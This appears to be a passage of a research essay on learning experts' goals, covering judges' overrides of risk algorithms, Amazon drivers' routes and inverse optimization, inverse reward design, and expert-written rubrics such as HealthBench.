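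Even with a single goal, judges can disagree with an algorithm for two reasons. They may rank defendants' risk differently, or they may agree on the ranking but be willing to release more people. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The table gives an invented example, with each row covering a similar group of 100 defendants.

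| Who decides | Released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with its usual cut-off | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Algorithm with a looser cut-off | 90 | 12 (13%) |
| Judge A | 90 | 12 (13%) |
| Judge B | 90 | 15 (17%) |
| Judge C | 90 | 10 (11%) |

Judge A does exactly as well as the algorithm would if it released 90 people, and differs from it only in being more lenient. Judge B is worse than the algorithm at telling who is risky, and Judge C is better. A simple comparison would make all three look worse than the algorithm, because their misconduct rates are higher than its rate at the usual cut-off.

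Selective labels make the second row hard to fill in with real data, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges jailed. As in the New York study, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For example, among defendants with scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80% might see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% might see it in 14%. A straight line through these points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for releasing everyone below the cut-off, as the algorithm would.

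On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Different goals do not seem to explain the poor results. A judge who cares mainly about violent crime might look unskilled on a measure that counts every missed court date, but the results were similar for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent crime separately. They were also similar within groups of defendants of the same race, age or education, so judges were not simply applying a different standard to one of those groups.

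The successful judges and the others used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. Most of this was on paper, because judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. It included notes about mental illness or a threat to a witness. In a survey, the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

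The successful judges also beat a model trained to predict their own decisions from the algorithm's inputs. In the New York bail simulation, by contrast, a model of the judges' decisions did better than the judges. The successful judges therefore seem to have had knowledge worth keeping. A court would have trouble acting on this because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the 10% reliably, although the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

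### Youth as a risk and as a reason for leniency

Sentencing judges may consider punishment and mercy as well as the risk of another crime. In 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommended that judges keep those with low scores out of jail or prison. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the score counted youth heavily against them. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more prior imprisonments as an adult added nine.

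Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the risk score influenced judges' decisions but did not determine them. Defendants who just qualified for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. But fewer than half of all the defendants with that recommendation avoided jail or prison. One judge, asked about such tools, dismissed them by comparing them to psychics.

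To find out why judges departed from the score, the researchers compared defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older defendants to avoid jail or prison. This is a large difference, since only 16% of the higher-risk group did so. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people.

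The judges do not seem to have departed from the scores because they had better information. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk measure from a larger set of facts about each defendant. If judges had been picking out people who were safer than their scores implied, this measure might have detected it, but it did not predict whom the judges would treat leniently. Stevenson and Doleac think it unlikely that the judges failed to realize that young people reoffend more often, because courts have long treated the young as less responsible for what they do, and every state has a separate system for juveniles. Even the judges who responded most to the score were lenient with young defendants.

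The best explanation is therefore that the judges had a different goal, and it affected many sentences. After Virginia introduced the score, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation. The researchers found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending. A study that evaluated the judges only by reoffending would have counted their leniency as a mistake, but they seem to have been applying a principle that the score left out.

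Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, and that earlier research therefore exaggerated judges' errors in them. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city also underperformed among defendants of similar age, which is evidence against this explanation for that court. The two studies are compatible if judges feel freer to show mercy when sentencing than when setting bail.

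Other departures in Virginia are harder to defend. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Statistically, this is like the leniency towards the young, since in both cases judges treated people with equal scores differently according to a personal characteristic. Whether either departure is principled or prejudiced depends on the law and on what people are prepared to defend in public, and the data do not settle it. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They add that strict adherence to the score would have put fewer people behind bars but lengthened the sentences of the young.

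### Hotline workers who were shown the wrong score

A technical fault in Allegheny County made it possible to study whether people notice when a system is wrong. For part of the time that call workers there used the child-protection score, some database searches wrongly returned zeros. A family with four earlier reports might appear to have none, so the worker would see a score of 12 instead of 18. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect ones, an experiment that would have been unethical to arrange.

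The workers paid attention to the score but did not follow it blindly. They sent investigators in about 45% of cases both before and after the county introduced it, but afterwards they chose more of the cases with high scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been about the same.

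Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the cases the screen marked for investigation by default, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers overrode wrong scores because they had access to other information. The workers heard the call and could open the family's records, where the earlier reports still appeared. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. New employees who have always had a score might not look as carefully. It is unclear whether listing the facts behind each score on the screen would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

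Most of this analysis compares workers' decisions with the score the tool should have displayed. Workers whose decisions matched that score had better information than the faulty tool, but this does not show that they could improve on a working one. A second outcome gives some independent support. After investigating the underestimated cases in the 11-to-15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. This outcome is known only for the calls that workers chose to investigate, so it cannot show which children they missed.

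Workers could override a correct score without distrusting the system, because the score left out much of what they had to consider and the county did not expect them to follow it every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore object to studies that equate following a system with trusting it.

### When an override is evidence of an unstated goal

Following a recommendation is just as ambiguous as overriding it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a judge is safer from blame when an algorithm has given the same advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election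 became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon returned to their usual habits, and misconduct barely changed. Judges have good reason not to state that they are also protecting their careers, and nobody would want a bail algorithm to adopt that goal.

Researchers can learn more about an expert's goals from a pattern of overrides than from a single override, particularly if they can observe how the pattern changes with new information. The three explanations predict different changes.

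| Change | Better information | Different goal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system receives the information the expert was using | Overrides become rarer | Overrides continue | Overrides continue |
| The expert sees how past overrides turned out on the system's measure | Overrides continue | Overrides continue | Overrides become rarer, if the expert learns |

If the planner gets live traffic reports, the driver no longer needs to correct it for burst water mains. If the depot shows the driver that the ring road is slower, a driver who was simply mistaken should go back to the high street. But a driver who wants to reach the customer with two missed deliveries will still take the ring road whenever that customer has a parcel, even though it takes six minutes longer. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental reverse of the first test, because the tool lost information that the workers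 still had. They departed from its scores more often where it had lost the most.

None of these studies ran both tests, so researchers have to rely on less direct signs. Overrides are good evidence of an unstated goal when they recur in a recognizable kind of case, among people with the same score, and the feature that distinguishes those cases does not predict a better result on the outcome the system is meant to predict. Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants meets these conditions, because youth predicts more reoffending. The evidence is stronger if the overrides improve another outcome that researchers can measure. Researchers found no such benefit when recruiters overruled the job test, so error remains the more likely explanation there, although they could check only one other outcome.

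Overrides that come from prejudice would also pass most of these tests, because they recur in a recognizable kind of case and may persist however much feedback experts get. The harsher treatment of Black defendants in Virginia was as systematic as the leniency towards young ones. Records of overrides can therefore help designers find out what experts are trying to do, but someone still has to ask the experts for their reasons and decide whether to build those reasons into the system.

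## Inferring experts' goals from what they do

An override shows where an expert disagrees with a system. A record of everything the expert does might show more, including aims they cannot put into words. In 2021 Amazon released thousands of its drivers' delivery routes and offered prizes for predicting the order in which drivers would make their stops.

### The Amazon routing challenge

Amazon's software plans a route for each van, but drivers often deviate from it, according to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). Drivers know where parking is easy and when traffic is bad. Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up the challenge to find methods that could learn this knowledge from routes drivers had taken.

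*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021), the winners' paper, describes the data. Entrants received 6,112 routes from 17 American depots, with an average of 148 stops per route. For every route they had the estimated travel time between each pair of stops, any promised delivery times and the order the driver had followed. Amazon also rated each route's quality as high, medium or low, without explaining the ratings. The entrants' programs then had to predict the drivers' order on 3,072 new routes.

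The fastest route was a poor prediction. On 1,107 highly rated routes, the drivers' order took 12.9% longer than the fastest one, or about 23 minutes. The scoring rule compared each predicted sequence with the driver's:

score = *S* × *T* / *E*

*S* measures how much the order of stops differs between the two sequences. *E* is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, and *T* is the total size of those edits in travel time, so *T*/*E* is the average size of an edit. Swapping two houses on the same street adds little to the score, while visiting a distant suburb at the wrong point adds more. A perfect match scores 0, and a random order scores about 0.915.

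This rule scores a route by how closely it matches the driver's, whether or not the driver did well. Drivers missed the promised delivery time at 647 of the 163,177 stops on the highly rated routes. When Cook and colleagues changed their best program to aim for those times, its score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215.

### Patterns in the delivery zones

Amazon divides each city into small zones with codes such as A-2.1E. Drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next, and they also visited the zones in a pattern. On one route the driver visited A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, then A-2.1B and A-2.2B, going back and forth as if mowing a lawn.

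The winning team turned these patterns into rules. Their program searched for a short route and added a penalty whenever the route broke a rule. It also looked up the past route from the same depot that shared the most zones with the new one, favouring highly rated routes, and tried to keep the shared zones in the same order. The table shows how the score on the 1,107 routes improved as the team added rules.

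| How the program chose the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Finish each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| Also finish each group of zones with similar codes | 0.038 |
| Also follow the zone order of a similar past route | 0.027 |
| Also go back and forth through the codes | 0.020 |
| Use the driver's actual zone order, which a real planner would not know | 0.005 |

The version that the team entered in the competition scored 0.0248 on the new routes, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.0353.

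It is less clear whose goal the program had learned. The drivers started with a route from Amazon's software and adjusted it. Amazon did not release the planned routes, so Cook and colleagues could not tell how much of what their program recovered was the drivers' behaviour and how much was Amazon's planning process. They also note that warehouse sorting and van loading can restrict the route. If a depot packs the van zone by zone, a driver who dislikes that order will probably still follow it.

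### Inverse optimization

Ordinary route planning starts with the cost of each leg and finds the cheapest route. *Inverse optimization* starts with the routes and looks for costs that would make them the cheapest. It assumes that the driver is minimizing some cost, which may include annoyance or risk as well as time. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, use a method with four steps:

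1. Guess the cost of every leg, for example from its length.
2. Find the cheapest route under those costs.
3. Compare it with the driver's route. Lower the cost of legs that only the driver used, and raise the cost of legs that only the calculated route used.
4. Repeat with the other recorded routes, many times over.

In an invented example, a van leaves a depot, visits stops A, B and C, and returns. The drive takes 10 minutes between the depot and A, 12 between the depot and B, 10 between the depot and C, 4 between A and B, 8 between B and C, and 9 between A and C. Each drive takes the same time in both directions, so a route and its reverse count as one, which leaves three different round trips.

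| Round trip | Cost at the start | Cost after one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Depot–A–B–C–depot | 10 + 4 + 8 + 10 = 32 | 11 + 4 + 9 + 10 = 34 |
| Depot–B–A–C–depot (the driver's) | 12 + 4 + 9 + 10 = 35 | 11 + 4 + 8 + 10 = 33 |
| Depot–A–C–B–depot | 10 + 9 + 8 + 12 = 39 | 11 + 8 + 9 + 11 = 39 |

At first, the trip at the top has the lowest total. It uses the legs depot–A and B–C, which the driver avoided, so the number for each goes up by one. The driver used depot–B and A–C instead, so the number for each of those goes down by one. The driver's trip now has the lowest total.

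But the driver may only have been avoiding the road between B and C, perhaps because it passes a school. The correction changed the costs of four legs, but raising the cost of B–C alone from 8 to 12 would also have made the driver's trip the cheapest, as would raising depot–A alone from 10 to 14. One day's route isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the driver readily goes from the depot to A on other days, the driver is more likely to be avoiding the road between B and C.

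Setting every cost to zero would make all routes tie for cheapest, so it would fit any driver's choice of route. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prevent this by handicapping the driver's route in the second step, so the learned costs have to favour it by a clear margin.

The Amazon data contain few repeated streets, so researchers learn costs between zones rather than between individual stops. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) published the newest of these results in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*. Their method learns the costs together with rules such as "stay within a group of zones", and estimates how strongly drivers keep to each rule.

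| Method | Score on the 3,072 test routes |
|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues' winning entry, 2021 | 0.0248 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, learned costs only | 0.0535 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, learned costs and zone patterns | 0.0302 |
| Holani and colleagues, distances only | 0.0633 |
| Holani and colleagues, learned costs only | 0.0571 |
| Holani and colleagues, learned costs and rules | 0.0533 |

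Five years after the competition, the newest method is much further from the drivers' routes than the winning entry. The newer method's advantage is that a manager can read the rules it has learned. In both inverse optimization studies, adding zone patterns worked better than using costs alone, but people had to think of those patterns first. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues found theirs by studying the drivers' sequences. Holani and colleagues used the data to choose among groupings from a list they had supplied.

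All of these scores compare predicted routes with old ones, so they don't measure whether drivers would follow the predicted routes, or whether they would deliver more parcels if they did.

### Learning from cases on which experts agree

Many experts' decisions are less reliable than a good driver's choice of route, so a system that copied all of them would copy many mistakes. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from experts only where they agree, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere.

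The main case is the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, where the label to be predicted is a child's removal from home. Call workers might investigate nearly every report about a family with a history of drug abuse, although the agency usually offers these families help and leaves the children at home. Most of those reports would count as low risk under that label.

Only one worker handles each call, so nobody can measure agreement between workers directly. The method estimates it by training a model to predict the workers' decisions and selecting the calls where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. That high probability could come from a single night-shift worker who always takes the same kind of call. The method therefore calculates how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions had slightly more weight, and drops calls where one or a few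 workers have too much influence. For the remaining calls, it replaces the recorded outcome with the workers' decision. It then trains a final model on the resulting mix of labels.

Using workers' decisions instead of recorded outcomes as labels for the selected calls helps if the decisions match the real goal more often than the outcomes do. For example, if the decisions are right in 90 of 100 such calls and the outcomes in 70, the switch cuts wrong labels from 30 to 10. It also supplies labels for calls that workers almost always close, which have no recorded outcome.

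De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. They checked the models against two outcomes that none of the models were trained on: whether the investigating social worker confirmed the allegation, and whether the agency offered the family services. The new model's highest-scoring calls included considerably more confirmed allegations and offers of services than those of a model trained only on removals, and the new model predicted removals about as well. A model trained only on workers' decisions also identified these cases but was much worse at predicting removals.

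This is good evidence that the removal label left out part of what the workers were looking for. It is weaker evidence about children's safety, because both extra outcomes depend on the judgment of social workers, who may share the call workers' beliefs, and both exist only for calls that someone investigated.

The method also assumes that experts who agree are right. To see what happens when they are wrong, the researchers used real vital signs from an emergency department to simulate 20 experts deciding which patients needed priority. The label was hospital admission, but the simulated goal also covered patients who were over 65 or in severe pain.

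| Simulated experts | AUROC, outcomes only | AUROC, outcomes and expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate about some patients, guessing about others | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| All turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| All turn away every woman | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The method avoided the bias in the middle row because the experts' decisions about women were too inconsistent to pass the 95% threshold. In the last row, those decisions were consistent enough to pass, so the model learned the prejudice as if it were expertise. Comparing how often a model selects men and women can help detect such bias, but a gap may also reflect real differences in need.

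The same threshold can exclude legitimate goals. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants, apparently on purpose, but far too inconsistently for this method to learn that goal.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Designers' instructions are also a kind of behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine should treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and should consider which situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

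In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes an objective for the robot and tests it in places that have only dirt and grass. The objective does not penalize lava, so when the robot later comes to a field of lava, it drives straight in.

The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they are considering. Formally, the probability that a designer with a certain true goal writes a particular objective is proportional to

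exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is how well the resulting behaviour serves the true goal in the test situations, and *β* is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing objectives. The machine uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely goals from the written objective.

Alice's tests contained no lava, so her objective would have produced the same behaviour in them whether she thought lava harmless or deadly. *V* is therefore the same for both possibilities, and the written objective gives the robot no reason to favour either. If the robot began with even odds, it still has them. It can be more confident about grass, because a mistake about grass would have shown up in the tests.

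The robot then plans cautiously. Suppose a direct path crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. Each dirt square carries a penalty of 1, and each lava square carries a penalty of either 1 or 100. The direct path's total penalty is 6 if lava is harmless and 204 if it is deadly. The detour's total is always 10, so a cautious robot takes the detour.

In simulations, robots that planned this way avoided the lava, even in a version where the designer had not given them a way to identify it. But the method requires information about which situations the designer considered, and the same caution would keep a delivery van off a good new road. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by accepting a separate objective for each environment and combining them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann,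 Shah and colleagues (2018) have the machine ask the designer to choose between possible objectives. This worked substantially better in new environments than using a single written objective.

The Jefferson County bus plan suggests how this might work outside a simulation, though nobody has tested it. Officials used to the old routes may have had no reason to say that afternoon runs should resemble morning ones. A planner that treated the instruction to use fewer buses as evidence of their goals could have detected that a plan with different morning and afternoon runs was outside their experience, and checked with the transport staff before adopting it.

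### Telling goals from errors

What people do depends on both what they want and how well they choose, and a record of their choices shows only the combined result. In an extreme case, a driver who wants the shortest trip and always picks the best route for that goal would make the same choices as one who wants the longest trip and always picks the worst route for that goal. Observing more trips would not distinguish the two, and preferring the simpler explanation would not help, because both are about equally simple. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) reaches this conclusion.

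A wrong assumption about how someone chooses can therefore produce a wrong account of what they want. Holani and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary production planner who wants the highest total return but never makes more than five products at one factory. Their method gave total return the same weight as two other aims until it accounted for such a limit, and then gave it almost 49 times the weight of either.

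Bad tools cause a similar confusion. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that a high learned penalty for a leg of a route may mean that drivers dislike it, but the data would look the same if Amazon's software rarely proposed it. A system trained on those routes could reproduce the old software's routing patterns as if they were the drivers' preferences.

Some uses do not require knowing why experts act as they do. Alibaba could predict when packers would switch boxes and give them easier instructions without knowing why they switched. This works while conditions stay the same, but if the depot starts loading vans differently, a planner needs to know whether drivers followed the old zone order by choice.

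Researchers can also look for behaviour that the tool did not influence. De-Arteaga and colleagues used calls from before Allegheny County introduced its risk score, so the score could not have affected the workers' decisions. Amazon could release its planned routes, which would let researchers study the changes drivers made. A depot could load some vans in a different order for a month. If the drivers' routes changed to match, their old routes were probably a result of the loading order.

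These comparisons still assume things about people, such as that drivers usually have a reason for the changes they make. Such assumptions are often sensible, and everyone makes similar ones to understand colleagues, but they have to be based on evidence other than the record of choices, such as experiments on how people make mistakes, interviews or written criteria. In an interview, for example, a driver could explain in a sentence that the parcels for the next zone were blocking the door.

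## Asking experts for their goals

In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of *expert systems* asked specialists how they reached their conclusions and wrote the answers as rules. These interviews supplied nearly all the knowledge in the first medical AI programs. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built to advise on serious bacterial infections, had about 500 rules. Under one, if bacteria in the blood had probably entered through the gut, that was moderately strong evidence that they belonged to a particular group.

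Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, called this work the field's bottleneck. Programming a computer to apply rules was fairly easy, but each rule took hours of a specialist's time, and a new one could conflict with old ones. According to *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026), which cites 1987 work by the psychologist Robert Hoffman, the greatest difficulty was with tacit judgments that depended on perceptual distinctions and contextual cues.

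The programs could still be accurate. In a 1979 JAMA study, eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's proposals acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases. In 19 difficult published cases, it identified 25 of the 43 confirmed diagnoses, while the patients' hospital doctors identified 28 and the experts who discussed the cases in print identified 35.

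Neither program entered routine practice. MYCIN had no connection to hospital records, so a doctor had to type in the patient's details by answering its questions, which could take half an hour. INTERNIST-1's developers judged it too unreliable for clinical use, partly because it could not reason about the order of events or explain its conclusions. Randolph Miller, one of them, later criticized the "Greek oracle" model, in which the doctor supplies the facts and waits for a diagnosis. Doctors usually wanted help with one part of a problem they were already solving. The developers of both programs had asked specialists how to diagnose without asking the eventual users what kind of help they wanted.

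### Walking through a real incident

Psychologists developed *cognitive task analysis* to get past the tidy, general account that experts tend to give of their work. In one common version, the interviewer asks for a real incident in which the expert's skill made a difference, and builds a timeline of it. For each decision, the interviewer then asks what the expert saw or heard, what they were trying to achieve, and what a novice would have missed. Finally, the interviewer changes a detail of the incident and asks whether the expert would have decided differently.

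Gary Klein, who helped develop the method, tells of a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed. The commander attributed the order to a sixth sense. When the interviewer went through the incident with him, he recalled that the living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, that water had little effect on the flames, and that the fire was strangely quiet. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor had muffled it. The commander had noticed that the fire wasn't behaving as he expected, but he hadn't worked out why.

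The cues experts name in such interviews still need testing. Neonatal nurses interviewed this way in the early 1990s named signs of infection in premature babies that were missing from the medical literature. Researchers can check such signs against later laboratory results.

Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) measured how much experts leave out. They filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck, and compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps compiled from detailed interviews. On average, the surgeons omitted 71% of the steps involving clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, the same surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after the interviewer's questions.

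The questions therefore recovered a good deal, but each surgeon still left out about a third of the steps. Combining several experts' accounts fills some of those gaps, though not the ones they all share. The study is also small, and it measured only the steps of a procedure. Aims may be harder to recover, since nobody can film a surgeon's reasons for preferring one acceptable result to another.

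### HealthBench

Experts writing a rubric need only say what a good answer to one task would contain, which is much narrower than describing all their work. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known medical example. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, written with the help of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others came from people trying to make models fail. The median conversation has 11 criteria.

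Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their own company's medical assistant. A user reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure.

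| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for emergency help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which Ravichandran and colleagues' procedure raises to 0. If the assistant had first told the user to call the rapid response team, its answer would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

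The first criterion requires the advice to come early, presumably because a frightened colleague may not read to the end. A doctor might not mention this requirement if asked how to treat a joint bleed. Because the physicians were reacting to a specific situation, they included part of the workflow in the score.

The point values are harder to justify. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians assigned weights without clearly explaining why one item ranks above another. Points can also offset each other. An answer that gave the fluids and the dose but never mentioned emergency help would score 0.2, or 0.6 without the penalty in the second row. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of the same kind, uses thresholds instead, so that doing well on some criteria cannot simply make up for doing poorly on others.

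### How far physicians agree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. That is less than the rate of about 35% expected if both had marked criteria as met at random, at the physicians' overall rate of 77%.

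Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8%, was specific to the case. The choice of criterion explained 15.8% and the identity of the physician only 2.4%, so strict and lenient graders were not the main cause of disagreement. Physicians split most often, 30% of the time, on criteria about whether the model should have asked for more information. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high in conversations that lacked context or were ambiguously worded as in conversations with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Some of the disagreement might therefore disappear if physicians had the missing facts, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

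HealthBench reports that its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both cases. The grader is therefore a fair substitute for one more physician, but this agreement doesn't make the criteria clear. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of "does not overstate certainty", which requires someone to decide how much certainty is too much.

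Breaking such criteria into smaller questions can help. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for judging personal health assistants with a tree of yes-or-no items. Agreement between the automatic scores and a panel of six experts rose from 0.29 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain shows that the items were easier to apply consistently, but not that they covered everything the experts cared about.

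### Newer versions of the test

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a version adapted for clinicians scored 59.0.

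The physicians may have scored low because they gave worse answers than the models, or because they left out points that other physicians had listed but that they thought a colleague would not need. The score alone does not show which explanation is right, and each is probably true of some answers.

The 4.4-point gap between the physicians and GPT-5.4 is also small compared with the effect of technical choices. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's medical system on the same tasks. It scored 62.7 with one model as the grader and 65.9 with another. Giving the system the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised its score by about 6 points under one grader, because 115 of the tasks included a follow-up question.

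*InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) has since dropped the original HealthBench from its set of medical tests because it no longer distinguished well between current models. On HealthBench Professional, the ten leading models in InclusionMed's November ranking did best at communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1. Their median for safety and ethics was 48.8, with individual scores from 21.0 to 62.5. All ten did worse at planning and carrying out treatment than at assessment and diagnosis.

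A rubric also reflects where its writers work, as Watson for Oncology reflected New York. Across the five tests that *InclusionMed* kept, 338 of 1,034 tasks had an identifiable location, and 318 of those were in the United States.

### Interviews about an AI's answers

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) combine cognitive task analysis with rubrics. Their company, Forum AI, held several hundred hours of interviews with senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The interviewers relied on actual AI outputs rather than abstract principles. They asked each expert which cues had shaped their judgment of an output, what it compared well or badly with, and what change would have altered the verdict.

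A small internal group turned the transcripts into written standards and revised them until other experts could apply them consistently. A separate pool of experts then labelled examples, and engineers adjusted an automatic judge until it reproduced the labels. The standards stayed fixed while the engineers adjusted the judge, so they could not redefine a good answer as whatever the judge could recognize.

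The company tested the method on AI answers about the news. For neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that starts with the user's request. It includes two rules that a simple instruction to "be balanced" would have left out. If the user asks for the case for one side, a neutral answer argues that side well instead of refusing. If the question rests on a false premise, the answer has to correct the premise.

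Two experts who had not written the standards then applied them independently. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much they agreed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The company required at least 0.67. The judge's F1 score measures how well its labels match the experts' final labels.

| Judgment | Agreement between experts | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
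| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rubrics for source quality from a short description and some examples. The agents' agreement with the experts on identifying bad sources was 0.03 and 0.30, where 0 is chance. The judge built on the expert standards reached 0.79.

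This is good evidence that the interviews produced distinctions the agents did not guess, but weaker evidence that the distinctions are right. The experts had defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents never saw any expert labels, so the comparison favoured the judge that had been given the definition. Even that judge's ranking of whole answers by source quality correlated only 0.37 with the experts' ranking. The method has so far been tested on news, although the company proposes it for medicine, defence and finance.

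### Systems that ask before they act

People who write a rubric have to guess which situations will come up, but a system that asks questions can raise them with the user as they arise. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call this *generative active task elicitation* in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their decisions on new examples. In different versions, the model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the person to judge.

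Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions, and the model used it in the same way. Questioning led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three topics, though the difference on the bread topic could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

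For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted a concrete example ending in ".edu", which showed that the written rule did not match what the participant wanted.

Later researchers have tried to train models to choose better questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from the *value of information*, which is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus that of the best action without asking.

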